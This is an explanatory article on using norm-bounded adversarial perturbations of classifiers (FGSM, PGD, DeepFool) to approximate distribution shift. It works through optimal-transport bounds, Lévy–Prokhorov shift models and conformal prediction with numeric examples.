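# Norm-bounded perturbations toward a decision boundary as a stand-in for distribution shift

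## What the method does and the terms it needs

Norm-bounded perturbations are changes to a model's inputs whose size stays within a chosen limit. One use is to make test data for conditions where nobody has collected any. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "diseased" or "healthy" for a patient record. Its developer trains it on one part of a dataset and holds back another part as a test set. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy on new data from the same source, called in-distribution data. It can be a poor estimate of accuracy on patients at a hospital with an older population, or on next year's patients at the same hospital. Such a difference between the test data and the data the model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

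The obvious remedy is to collect data from the other hospital, but Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that collecting new data often costs too much and is sometimes impossible. A lender, for example, can't ethically force customers to spend differently to test a loan model. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead search the existing test set for the subgroup on which the model does worst. They acknowledge that this covers only situations already in the test set. Records from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department. For images, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, describe a similar shortage of examples that show one specified change, and found that attempts to generate them often introduced other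 changes as well.

*Control+Shift* (2024) notes that the exact intensity of a distribution shift typically cannot be calculated from a finite number of high-dimensional samples. Researchers can still estimate it roughly. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) advises those who simulate a shift to report its degree, for instance by training a simple classifier to distinguish the old data from the new. The distance between the two datasets is then 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate. This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

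In principle, perturbations avoid both difficulties. They can be applied to any labelled test set, and the developer sets the size of every change.

### The method in three steps

1. Take inputs from an ordinary test set, together with their labels.
2. Add to each input x a perturbation δ no larger than a fixed radius ε, and choose its direction so that the input moves toward a classifier's decision boundary, or across it.
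3. Run the model under test on the changed inputs and compare its errors with those it makes on the originals.

The second step produces the perturbed dataset. It needs a classifier, called the reference model, so that it can move inputs toward that classifier's decision boundary. The reference model may be the model under test or a different one. Each changed input keeps its old label, on the assumption that changes that are small under the chosen measure don't change the true class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation, since a point close to a labelled point inherits its label. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to relabel the changed inputs.

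The practice is common. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tests a shift detector on images perturbed at several radii, as well as on rotated and noisy images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses images perturbed at three radii, along with programmed corruptions, to examine confidence scores where they are likely to be less reliable. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 26 papers on choosing test inputs, of which 11 used perturbed data of this kind, 8 used corruptions and 2 used naturally shifted data.

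### Scores, boundary and margin

A classifier computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are the outputs of the last layer and are called logits. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that networks usually convert logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps them in the same order. *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (2022) calls the set of inputs that receive the same class a decision region. The decision boundary is the set of points where regions with different classes meet.

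The margin of an input is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. A perturbation moves an input toward the boundary if it lowers the margin, and across the boundary if it makes a positive margin negative.

In a simple two-class example, each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. Class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and class B always scores 0, so the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The input (3, 1), whose true class is A, has a class A score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Because class B scores 0, the input's margin is also 8.

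Adding δ = (−1, −1) changes the input to (2, 0) and lowers its score from 8 to 1, which moves it toward the boundary but not across it. With δ = (−1.2, −1.2), the input becomes (1.8, −0.2), its score is −0.4, and the classifier gets it wrong. The effect depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. The perturbation (1, −1) changes each feature by the same magnitude as (−1, −1) but lowers the score only from 8 to 7.

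### Norms and balls

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, which is a list of changes, as a single number. The l_p norm raises the absolute value of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, this approaches the l_∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change.

| Norm | What it adds up to | Size of (−1, −1) | Ball of radius 1 around (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
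| l_1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 2 | a diamond with corners at (2, 1), (4, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2) |
| l_2 | the straight-line length | about 1.41 | a disc |
| l_∞ | the largest absolute change | 1 | a square, x₁ from 2 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 2 |

The ball of radius ε around x is the set of points that a perturbation of size ε or less can reach. In the example, the perturbation (−1, −1) moves the input to a corner of the square. A tester working at radius 1 may therefore use it under l_∞ but not under l_1 or l_2.

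For images, the features are pixel values, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions. An l_∞ radius of 8/255 lets all of those values change at the same time, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

An input's boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the reference model's prediction. Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to measure robustness. A tester can fix the radius of the ball around each input, find the highest loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) inside each ball, and average these losses over the test set. Or the tester can average the boundary distances. The algorithms for finding such perturbations all have to approximate, because searching a ball exactly in so many dimensions is usually impractical.

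### Kinds of distribution shift

The data consist of inputs x with labels y. Zhang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in how often inputs occur, while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. The usual examples are a new scanner or a different writing style. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. To imitate label shift, Zhang and colleagues resampled a set of handwritten digits until zeros made up about 34% of it and sevens, eights and nines 2% each.

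The proportions of different groups can also change, as when a clinic starts seeing older patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a more specific case, in which the patients stay the same but doctors change how they order tests.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. If a new guideline lowers the blood-pressure threshold for a diagnosis, the correct label for the same record can change. In the linear example, suppose the true rule for class A becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 15. The input (3, 1) gives 13, so it now belongs to class B, but the classifier still assigns it to class A.

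A perturbed dataset changes the inputs but keeps every label, so its class proportions match those of the original test set. This makes it a form of covariate shift, as Zhang and colleagues classify it, and it can't test the effect of changes in class proportions or in the rule that assigns labels to inputs. The idea that perturbed samples amount to draws from another distribution goes back at least to *TIP* (2017), which lists attacks on a model and ordinary domain shift as two ways to produce such a distribution. A theorem makes the link between norm balls and shifted distributions exact.

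Covariate shifts also differ in origin. A natural shift arises from new data collection, places, times or populations. A synthetic corruption is a programmed change, such as blur, noise or fog, applied without regard to the model under test. The perturbations in a perturbed dataset are also programmed, but the program uses the reference model at every step.

### Security tests and stand-ins for shift

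Bounded perturbations were developed in computer security, but they also arose from work on interpreting image networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could get past a linear spam filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which a score changes fastest, under a cap on the total change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same kind of perturbation while trying to interpret what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction and expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

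Gilmer and colleagues add that the norm ball began as a toy problem, which its inventors chose because it made evaluation easy. Most later researchers nonetheless wrote about attackers and defences. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the ball describes real attackers well, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Safety researchers then took up the same perturbations as stress tests. According to Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, safety researchers often treat a successful attack as a conservative indicator and count an input as unsafe if any attack on it succeeds.

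Whether that is reasonable depends on what the tester wants to know. A security test checks whether a harmful input exists within the attacker's reach, however rare it is, because an attacker will go looking for it. A directed search may well find a failure that random trials would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

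A developer who expects a new hospital and no attacker needs to know how often inputs that cause errors will occur. The linear example shows how this differs from whether such inputs exist. Among perturbations of l_2 length 2, the one that heads straight for the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6). It moves (3, 1) to (1.8, −0.6) and lowers the score to −2, so an input that causes an error exists. If the direction is random, the perturbation crosses the boundary only when it falls within about 37 degrees of the straight route, which happens about 20% of the time. The probability that a random perturbation of a given size causes an error is called the perturbation risk, so here it is about 20%.

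The gap is far wider in high dimensions. Rossolini compared attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a random search at the same radius. The search tried up to 700,000 perturbations per image and counted an image as a failure if any of them caused an error. It still produced failures on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large radii.

Random noise also differs from the changes a new hospital brings, so a low perturbation risk doesn't show that a model will handle those changes. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) give two conditions that a set of artificial changes should meet to stand in for real ones. It should contain something close to each real change, and it should give the real changes a high probability. A small ball can easily fail the first condition, because a photograph taken at dusk differs from the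 daylight version by much more than 8 brightness steps in most pixels. It can't meet the second on its own, because it doesn't assign probabilities to the changes it contains.

Any search for the worst case runs this risk, whether or not it uses norms. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example from laboratory testing in which the worst fifth of the data corresponds to a clinic that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. Some researchers design their studies around the difference between benign and adversarial shifts. *USAD* (2026) treats a newly collected image test set as benign and a perturbed one as adversarial, and measures how well a detector flags the second without flagging the first.

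Zhang and colleagues report that a small digit classifier scored 98.68% on the original test set, 92.76% when half the set came from a separate collection of handwriting, and 50.06% when that half contained perturbed digits instead. If accuracy on the original half stayed the same, the classifier got roughly 87% of the new handwriting right and almost none of the perturbed digits.

The choice of model also depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an ordinary image classifier and one that its developers had hardened against bounded perturbations, which made it less accurate on normal inputs. The hardened model is the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation uses the attack's success rate and how often attackers are present, which the developer has to estimate from knowledge of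 where the model will run.

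## What kind of distribution shift the perturbations represent

A perturbed dataset represents a shift in which every input moves a short distance and keeps its label. Many shifts fit this description, and each perturbed dataset is an example of only one. A theorem from optimal transport connects the highest loss inside the norm balls with the highest loss over all such shifts. Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

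### The distance between two distributions

Suppose this year's patient records follow a distribution P and next year's follow a distribution Q. We can compare the two by moving the records in P until they follow Q. A coupling is a plan for doing this. It sends the records at each position x to one or more new positions x′. P and Q usually have many couplings, and some move the records much farther than others.

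The ∞-Wasserstein distance, written W∞, is the length of the longest move under the coupling that keeps the longest move as short as possible. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, write it as

W∞(P, Q) = inf_π ess sup ‖x − x′‖

Here π ranges over the couplings, "inf" is the smallest value that the couplings reach or approach, and "ess sup" is the longest move, ignoring pairs with probability zero. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) points out that W∞(P, Q) is at most ε exactly when some coupling moves no mass further than ε.

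Equivalently, for every region A, the share of Q within distance ε of A must be at least as large as the share of P inside A. If 30% of this year's patients have a blood pressure between 140 and 150 and ε is 5, then at least 30% of next year's must have one between 135 and 155.

Labels stay fixed because P and Q are compared within each class. Diseased patients in P map to diseased patients in Q, healthy patients map to healthy patients, and the proportions of the two classes don't change.

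### Worst-case loss and the worst shift

The theorem equates two quantities. One is the expected worst-case loss, the average of the highest losses in the balls, which Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, define with labels held fixed:

R(ε) = E over (x, y) from P of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The other is the highest expected loss under any shift of limited size:

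S(ε) = max over Q within ε of P in every class, of E over (x, y) from Q of [ loss(x, y) ]

Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that R(ε) = S(ε). The main argument is short.

To show that S(ε) is at least R(ε):

1. Move each input x to the point in its ball where the loss is highest, and leave its label alone.
2. The moved inputs follow some distribution Q. Pairing each input with its moved copy gives a coupling in which no pair is more than ε apart, so Q is within ε of P in every class.
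3. The expected loss on Q is the average of the highest losses, which is R(ε). Since S(ε) is the maximum over all such distributions, it can't be lower than this.

To show that S(ε) is at most R(ε):

1. Take any Q within ε of P in every class.
2. By the definition of the distance, some coupling pairs each x from P with an x′ from Q that has the same label and lies at most ε away.
3. Because x′ is in the ball around x, the loss at x′ can't exceed the highest loss in that ball.
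4. Average both sides over all the pairs. The losses at the points x′ average to the expected loss on Q, and the highest losses average to R(ε). No Q within the distance can therefore have an expected loss above R(ε).

This version skips some technicalities. If no point in a ball reaches the highest loss, the tester can use points that come as close to it as desired. The distance is an infimum, so one must also prove that some coupling attains it. Pydi and Jog do this by taking couplings whose longest moves are below ε + 1/n and showing that a subsequence converges to a coupling whose moves stay within ε. For very irregular decision regions, the average of the worst-case losses may not be well defined, and part of Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper gives conditions under which it is. On a finite test set the average is a finite sum, so this problem doesn't arise.

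The linear classifier from the introduction illustrates the equality. It scores class A as 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. A move of l_2 length 1 changes this score by at most 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose there are five test inputs, all of class A, with scores of −1, 3, 4, 8 and 12. The classifier gets the input at −1 wrong, so its error before any shift is 20%. The other four are at distances of 0.6, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 from the boundary. At radius 1, the inputs with scores of 3 and 4 can also cross the boundary, so the worst-case error is 60%. By the theorem, this is the highest error that a shift can produce if it moves each of these inputs by at most 1.

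Distributionally robust optimization judges a decision by the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. It appealed partly because planning for the worst single outcome can be too cautious. This advantage disappears when the distance is W∞, because every input then has its own worst outcome in the worst distribution.

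### Consequences for testing

If a tester searches every ball exactly, the worst-case error they measure is an upper bound on the error under every shift within the radius, including shifts nobody has thought of. The tester doesn't need data from any of these shifts. The bound still has sampling error because the test set is a sample from P. With 1,000 test inputs and a worst-case error of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

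Searches of large networks are approximate and can miss errors. Suppose a search in the five-input example finds the crossing at distance 0.6 but misses the one at 0.8. The measured error is then 40%, although a shift within the same radius would cause 60%. The measured error is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the gap between them depends on the strength of the search.

A perturbation that only moves inputs toward the boundary gives no upper bound on the classifier's error under shift. If the tester moves each of the four correct inputs 0.5 toward the boundary, the classifier still gets all four right and the error stays at 20%. The moved inputs form a distribution within radius 1 of the original, so the tester has learned how the classifier does under one permitted shift. When the reference model differs from the model under test, even an exact search of the reference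 model's errors gives no upper bound on the highest error of the other model, because its boundary lies somewhere else.

The worst-case error is also only an upper bound. A worst-case error of 60% doesn't imply an error near 60% on next year's data, since next year's patients may shift along the boundary or away from it. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) fitted a prediction band to data from 12 flights of a NASA scale-model aircraft and estimated that the band's worst-case miss rate was between 4.8% and 12%. The band missed 1.9% of the points from four further flights.

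### Shifts outside the ball

Changes in group proportions often fall outside the W∞ ball. For example, two groups of patients with the same diagnosis might have records that lie 10 units apart. If each group makes up half of the patients this year and the split is 60 to 40 next year, a tenth of the records have to move 10 units to match the new distribution. W∞ is therefore 10, even though the other nine-tenths stay where they are, and a test at radius 1 does not cover this shift. When groups overlap, a small change in their proportions can fit inside the ball, because many short moves can add up to the same change.

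In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) call changes of this type sub-population shifts and distinguish them from data corruptions, which change the inputs themselves. They cite studies in which models that performed well under sub-population shifts remained vulnerable to corruptions. A perturbed dataset covers only small corruptions and leaves the weight of every test input unchanged.

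The perturbations also don't represent changes in class proportions, as explained in the introduction, or new classes. If patients start to arrive with a disease absent from the classifier's training data, perturbing existing test inputs can't produce examples of them, because each input keeps its original label and none is labeled with the new disease.

A few inputs that move far are also enough to take a shift out of the ball, because W∞ depends only on the longest move, not on how many inputs make it. If a faulty sensor changes one record in 10,000 by 50 units and leaves the rest untouched, W∞ is 50, even though the shift can raise the error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

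### Shifts of limited average distance

The ordinary Wasserstein distance avoids this by using the average move instead of the longest, minimized over all couplings of P and Q. The faulty sensor moves the data by an average of 50/10,000 = 0.005, while the change from a 50–50 to a 60–40 split moves it by an average of 1.

Worst-case error inside norm balls also gives a bound for shifts measured in this way. If the average distance is at most μ, then for any radius R,

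error under the shift ≤ worst-case error at radius R + μ/R

Campi and colleagues prove this by splitting the inputs according to how far they move:

1. Take a coupling with an average move of μ. If more than a share μ/R of the inputs moved further than R, these moves alone would bring the average above μ. The share that moves further than R is therefore at most μ/R. This step is Markov's inequality.
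2. An input that moves at most R can end in an error only if there is an error somewhere in its ball of radius R. The worst-case error at R already counts every such input.
3. Assume that all the inputs that move further than R end in errors, and add the two shares.

For example, suppose the worst-case error at R = 2 is 20% and the shift moves inputs by a distance of 0.1 on average. At most 0.1/2 = 5% of the inputs move further than 2, so the error under the shift is at most 25%.

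The tester chooses the radius R, which isn't a property of the shift. A larger R makes μ/R smaller but raises the worst-case error, so trying several values can tighten the bound. In the five-input example, a shift that moves the two correct inputs nearest the boundary just across it has an average move of (0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 0.28 and an error of 60%. At R = 1, the bound for this shift is 60% + 28% = 88%. Just below R = 0.6, no correct input can cross, so the worst-case error is 20% and the bound falls to about 67%.

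The argument applies to error rates, which count each mistake as 1. An unbounded loss could become very large on the few inputs that move far, and μ/R wouldn't account for this. Khim and Loh find a related drawback for linear classifiers. The standard guarantee over a Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance moved, adds the same penalty however many inputs have a comfortable margin, whereas a bound for fixed-radius perturbations can reduce the penalty as that number grows. The Wasserstein guarantee is therefore relatively conservative when the classifier is already robust.

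A more practical limitation is that the tester has to know μ. Campi and colleagues assume the tester does, but someone who needs a substitute for real shifted data because they have none from the new hospital can't measure μ directly.

### A share of the data that may move anywhere

The Lévy–Prokhorov model describes a shift with two numbers. Most inputs move by at most ε, and a share ρ may move anywhere. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, define the underlying quantity as

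LP_ε(P, Q) = inf_π Pr( ‖z − z′‖ > ε )

where z is an input together with its label. This is the smallest share of the data that has to move further than ε. A shift belongs to the model if the share is at most ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues show that every such shift breaks down into a W∞ move of at most ε, followed by a replacement of at most a share ρ of the data. With ρ = 0 the model reduces to the W∞ ball. With ε = 0 it allows only replacement, and ρ then limits what statisticians call the total variation distance.

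The same split into near and far moves shows that the error under such a shift is at most the worst-case error at radius ε plus ρ. The μ/R bound is the special case with ε = R and ρ = μ/R. Stating ρ directly can give a much tighter bound when few inputs move but move far. For the patients whose split changes from 50–50 to 60–40, the average distance is 1, so a tester who chooses R = 2 has to add 50 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1, the tester adds only 10 and can use a much smaller radius. Because z includes the label, ρ can also cover changed class proportions and new classes, as long as they affect no more than a fraction ρ of the data.

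Aolaritei and colleagues developed the model for conformal prediction, a method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of classes. The developer first scores each image in a calibration set, for instance as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the true class. For a target of 90%, the developer finds the threshold that 90% of these scores fall below. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is below the threshold. The coverage, which is the share of sets that include the true class, should be about 90%. Under a Lévy–Prokhorov shift of the scores, the developer takes a higher percentile to allow for ρ, then adds ε to the threshold.

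Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated a network on 1,000 clean images and evaluated it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. They used Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, each at five severity levels. Without an allowance for shift, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe.

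The shift model lets scores move by up to 0.002 and lets 2% of them move by any amount. A W∞ model, also tested, lets scores move by up to 0.008, with no exceptions. The results below are for the mildest level of motion blur. Two of the methods also allow for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

| Allowance for shift | Extra allowance for calibration | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size |
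|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 classes |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | no | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 classes |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | yes | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 classes |
| W∞ only | yes | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 classes |

The Lévy–Prokhorov allowance restored the coverage, but Long and colleagues had chosen its size so that the simpler version would reach 90% at the mildest severity. Two numbers can therefore describe this corruption adequately, but the experiment didn't test whether a developer could have picked them in advance. All of the methods lost coverage at higher severities because the fixed allowance was too small. The allowances also apply to the network's scores, so they don't measure how far the corruptions moved the images in pixel space.

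The comparison between the two models is inconclusive. The W∞ method reached 90% coverage in every trial and produced smaller sets, but in 3% of trials its threshold rose so high that the sets contained all 1,000 classes. When Long and colleagues varied ε and ρ separately, set size grew steeply with ε and more gently with ρ.

They also tried a change of population. A simple model predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later. They calibrated it on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning ones. Circles meant to contain 90% of the true positions contained only 67%. With an allowance of 5 metres and a 5% share, coverage rose to 90.5%, but the radius of the circles grew from about 20 to 30 metres.

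### Why the boundary is the cheapest target

Blanchet and colleagues evaluate a model's stability by fixing an error rate and looking for the smallest shift that reaches it, whereas the setup so far fixes the size of the shift and leaves the error unknown. A model that needs a larger shift to reach that error rate is more stable.

The cost of a perturbation has two parts: θ₁ times the squared l_2 distance an input moves, and θ₂ times a penalty that grows with the change in the input's weight. Changing a label has infinite cost. Setting θ₂ to infinity fixes the weights, so the analysis covers only movement of inputs, while setting θ₁ to infinity fixes the inputs and leaves only sub-population shifts.

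With 0/1 loss, where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the solution is simple. Let d* be the squared distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, and let h be the value that the calculation assigns to one more error. The net gain from an input is then

max(0, h − θ₁d*)

Each input moves to its nearest error if that error is less than h away, and otherwise stays where it is. Stopping short of the boundary or going further past it would add distance without causing more errors. A larger h moves inputs that start further from an error, so h is raised until the error rate reaches its target.

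In the five-input example, if the target error rate is 60% and θ₁ = 1, two more inputs have to cross the boundary, because the classifier already gets one wrong. Moving the inputs at distances 0.6 and 0.8 gives the smallest total squared distance, which averages (0.36 + 0.64)/5 = 0.2 over the five inputs. Both end up just past the boundary, and the other three inputs don't move.

If the weights can also change, inputs that are already misclassified, or that need only a small move to become so, gain weight and the rest lose it. One penalty that Blanchet and colleagues use is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. With this penalty and θ₁ = θ₂ = h = 1, the weights of the five inputs change from 20% each to about 34%, 24%, 18%, 12% and 12%. With these new weights, the same two moves produce an error of 75%.

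Campi and colleagues saw the effect of aiming at the boundary when they tested their μ/R bound. They drew 500 random points from a disc of radius 1 and took the smallest convex region that contained them all. A new point counted as an error if it fell outside. They then shifted the distribution by an average distance of 0.001 in two ways. Moving the outermost points to the edge of the disc gave an error of 7.2%, because many of those points were already outside the region and moving them added no error. Moving points from just inside the region's boundary to just outside it gave 11.8%. The bound was 20.9%, and it has to hold for any starting distribution, not just a uniform disc.

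The preference for the boundary depends on penalizing moves by their distance. Under a W∞ limit, every move within the radius is equally acceptable, so an input that crosses the boundary by a wide margin counts the same as one that barely crosses. A small shift also isn't necessarily a likely one, because a change of scanner or season doesn't select the inputs nearest to a classifier's boundary and push them over it. The smallest harmful shift therefore indicates how little change could cause a given error rate, but its probability remains unknown.

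## Moving an input toward or across the boundary

In the five-input example, each input's distance to the boundary was the absolute value of its score divided by 5. A similar division works for any linear score under any l_p norm with p of at least 1. Most methods for neural networks repeat this division on a linear approximation of the network.

### The best step for a linear score

A linear score has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. In the running example, w = (3, 4) and b = −5. Class B always scores 0, so f(x) is also the margin of a class A input. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ and puts the input on the boundary when w·δ = −f(x).

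Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. The l_2 norm is its own dual, while l_1 and l_∞ are duals of each other. If δ takes an input from a positive score to the boundary, the left side equals f(x), so the size of δ is at least f(x)/‖w‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this minimum, which gives

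boundary distance = f(x) / ‖w‖_q

Under l_2 the shortest perturbation points straight against the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

The input (3, 1) has a score of 8 and the weights (3, 4) have an l_2 norm of 5, so the input's l_2 distance from the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6. The perturbation −8/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28) moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0. The l_∞ distance is 8/7, the score divided by the weights' l_1 norm, and the l_1 distance is 8/4 = 2, the score divided by their l_∞ norm.

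By the same formula, a perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖_q. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on the score. If a linear score has n features with an average absolute weight of m, an l_∞ perturbation of size ε can change it by up to εmn, which grows with the number of features. For a colour image with 150,528 values and an average absolute weight of 0.001, a change of 8/255 per value can shift the score by about 4.7. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of its contributions cancel.

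### Several classes

With more than two classes, the true class has a separate boundary with each of the others. If all the scores are linear, the distance from an input of class y to its boundary with class j is

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖_q

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate this for every other class and move the input toward the nearest boundary.

The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the running example gains a class C that scores 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. At (3, 1), class A scores 8, class C scores 6 and class B scores 0, so the margin is 2. The weights of A and C differ by (1, 0), whose norm is 1, so the boundary with C is 2/1 = 2 away. The boundary with B is 1.6 away, so the shortest way out of class A leads to B. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the margin is proportional to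 the boundary distance if all the weight differences have the same dual norm. This example doesn't meet that condition because the norms are 5 and 1.

A tester who cares about one error, such as a malignant tumour classified as benign, can run a targeted search, which moves the input toward the boundary between those two classes only. The resulting perturbation may be larger than the smallest one that causes any error.

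### One gradient step

A maximum-loss method fixes the radius ε and looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In a neural network this isn't a linear function of the input, but Goodfellow and colleagues approximate it by one:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x. Under l_∞, the perturbation that raises this approximation the most changes every feature by ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient:

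δ = ε sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient, computed in a single backward pass. In the running example, the loss rises as the score falls, so both signs are negative. With ε = 1, FGSM gives the perturbation (−1, −1) from the introduction, which moves (3, 1) to (2, 0).

FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a two-class model with a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

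For l_2, the single step is ε times the gradient divided by its length. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use both versions to perturb a whole dataset. They train a first classifier, the reference model, on clean data, hold it fixed while they perturb the data against it, and then train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

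How well one gradient step works depends on how close to linear the network is around the input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the gradient of the loss usually lies close to the direction of the smallest l_2 perturbation, although the loss curves strongly in a few directions. Many networks divide the input space into small regions in which the scores are exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version passes through more of these regions than a line in a random direction. The gradient can therefore point in a useful direction and still give a poor estimate of the loss at the end of the step.

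### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with many smaller ones and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the l_∞ version, which works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every feature by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
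3. If the new point lies outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point in the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times or until the loss stops rising.
5. Run the search again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

Projection limits each feature to between x − ε and x + ε under l_∞, and shortens the total perturbation to length ε under l_2. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form of the step, which also depends on the norm because it follows the steepest direction for the norm chosen.

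In the running example, PGD with an l_∞ radius of 1 and a step size of 0.4 starts at the random point (3.5, 0.7). The first step leads to (3.1, 0.3). The second would lead to (2.7, −0.1), but the ball only extends down to x₂ = 0, so projection moves the point to (2.7, 0). Two more steps and projections take it to (2.3, 0) and then (2, 0), where it stays. This is the same corner that FGSM reached in one step. PGD's extra steps don't improve on FGSM here because the score is linear. In a network, the gradient changes along the way, so PGD can change direction.

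The step size α and the number of steps have to be chosen together. A feature that starts at one edge of a ball of radius ε needs at least 2ε/α steps to reach the other edge, which is eight steps when ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Steps that are too large can jump back and forth across a narrow peak in the loss. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, note that iterative methods without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size, and they draw it at random.

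Restarts also help show whether the search has found a typical maximum. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so two runs on the same test set can produce different images with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other gradient-based methods won't find much higher losses, but they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist.

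PGD normally continues after the input has crossed the boundary, because the loss is still rising. A tester who only needs an error can stop at the first crossing. The size of the perturbation at that point depends on the random start and the step size, so it is a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary.

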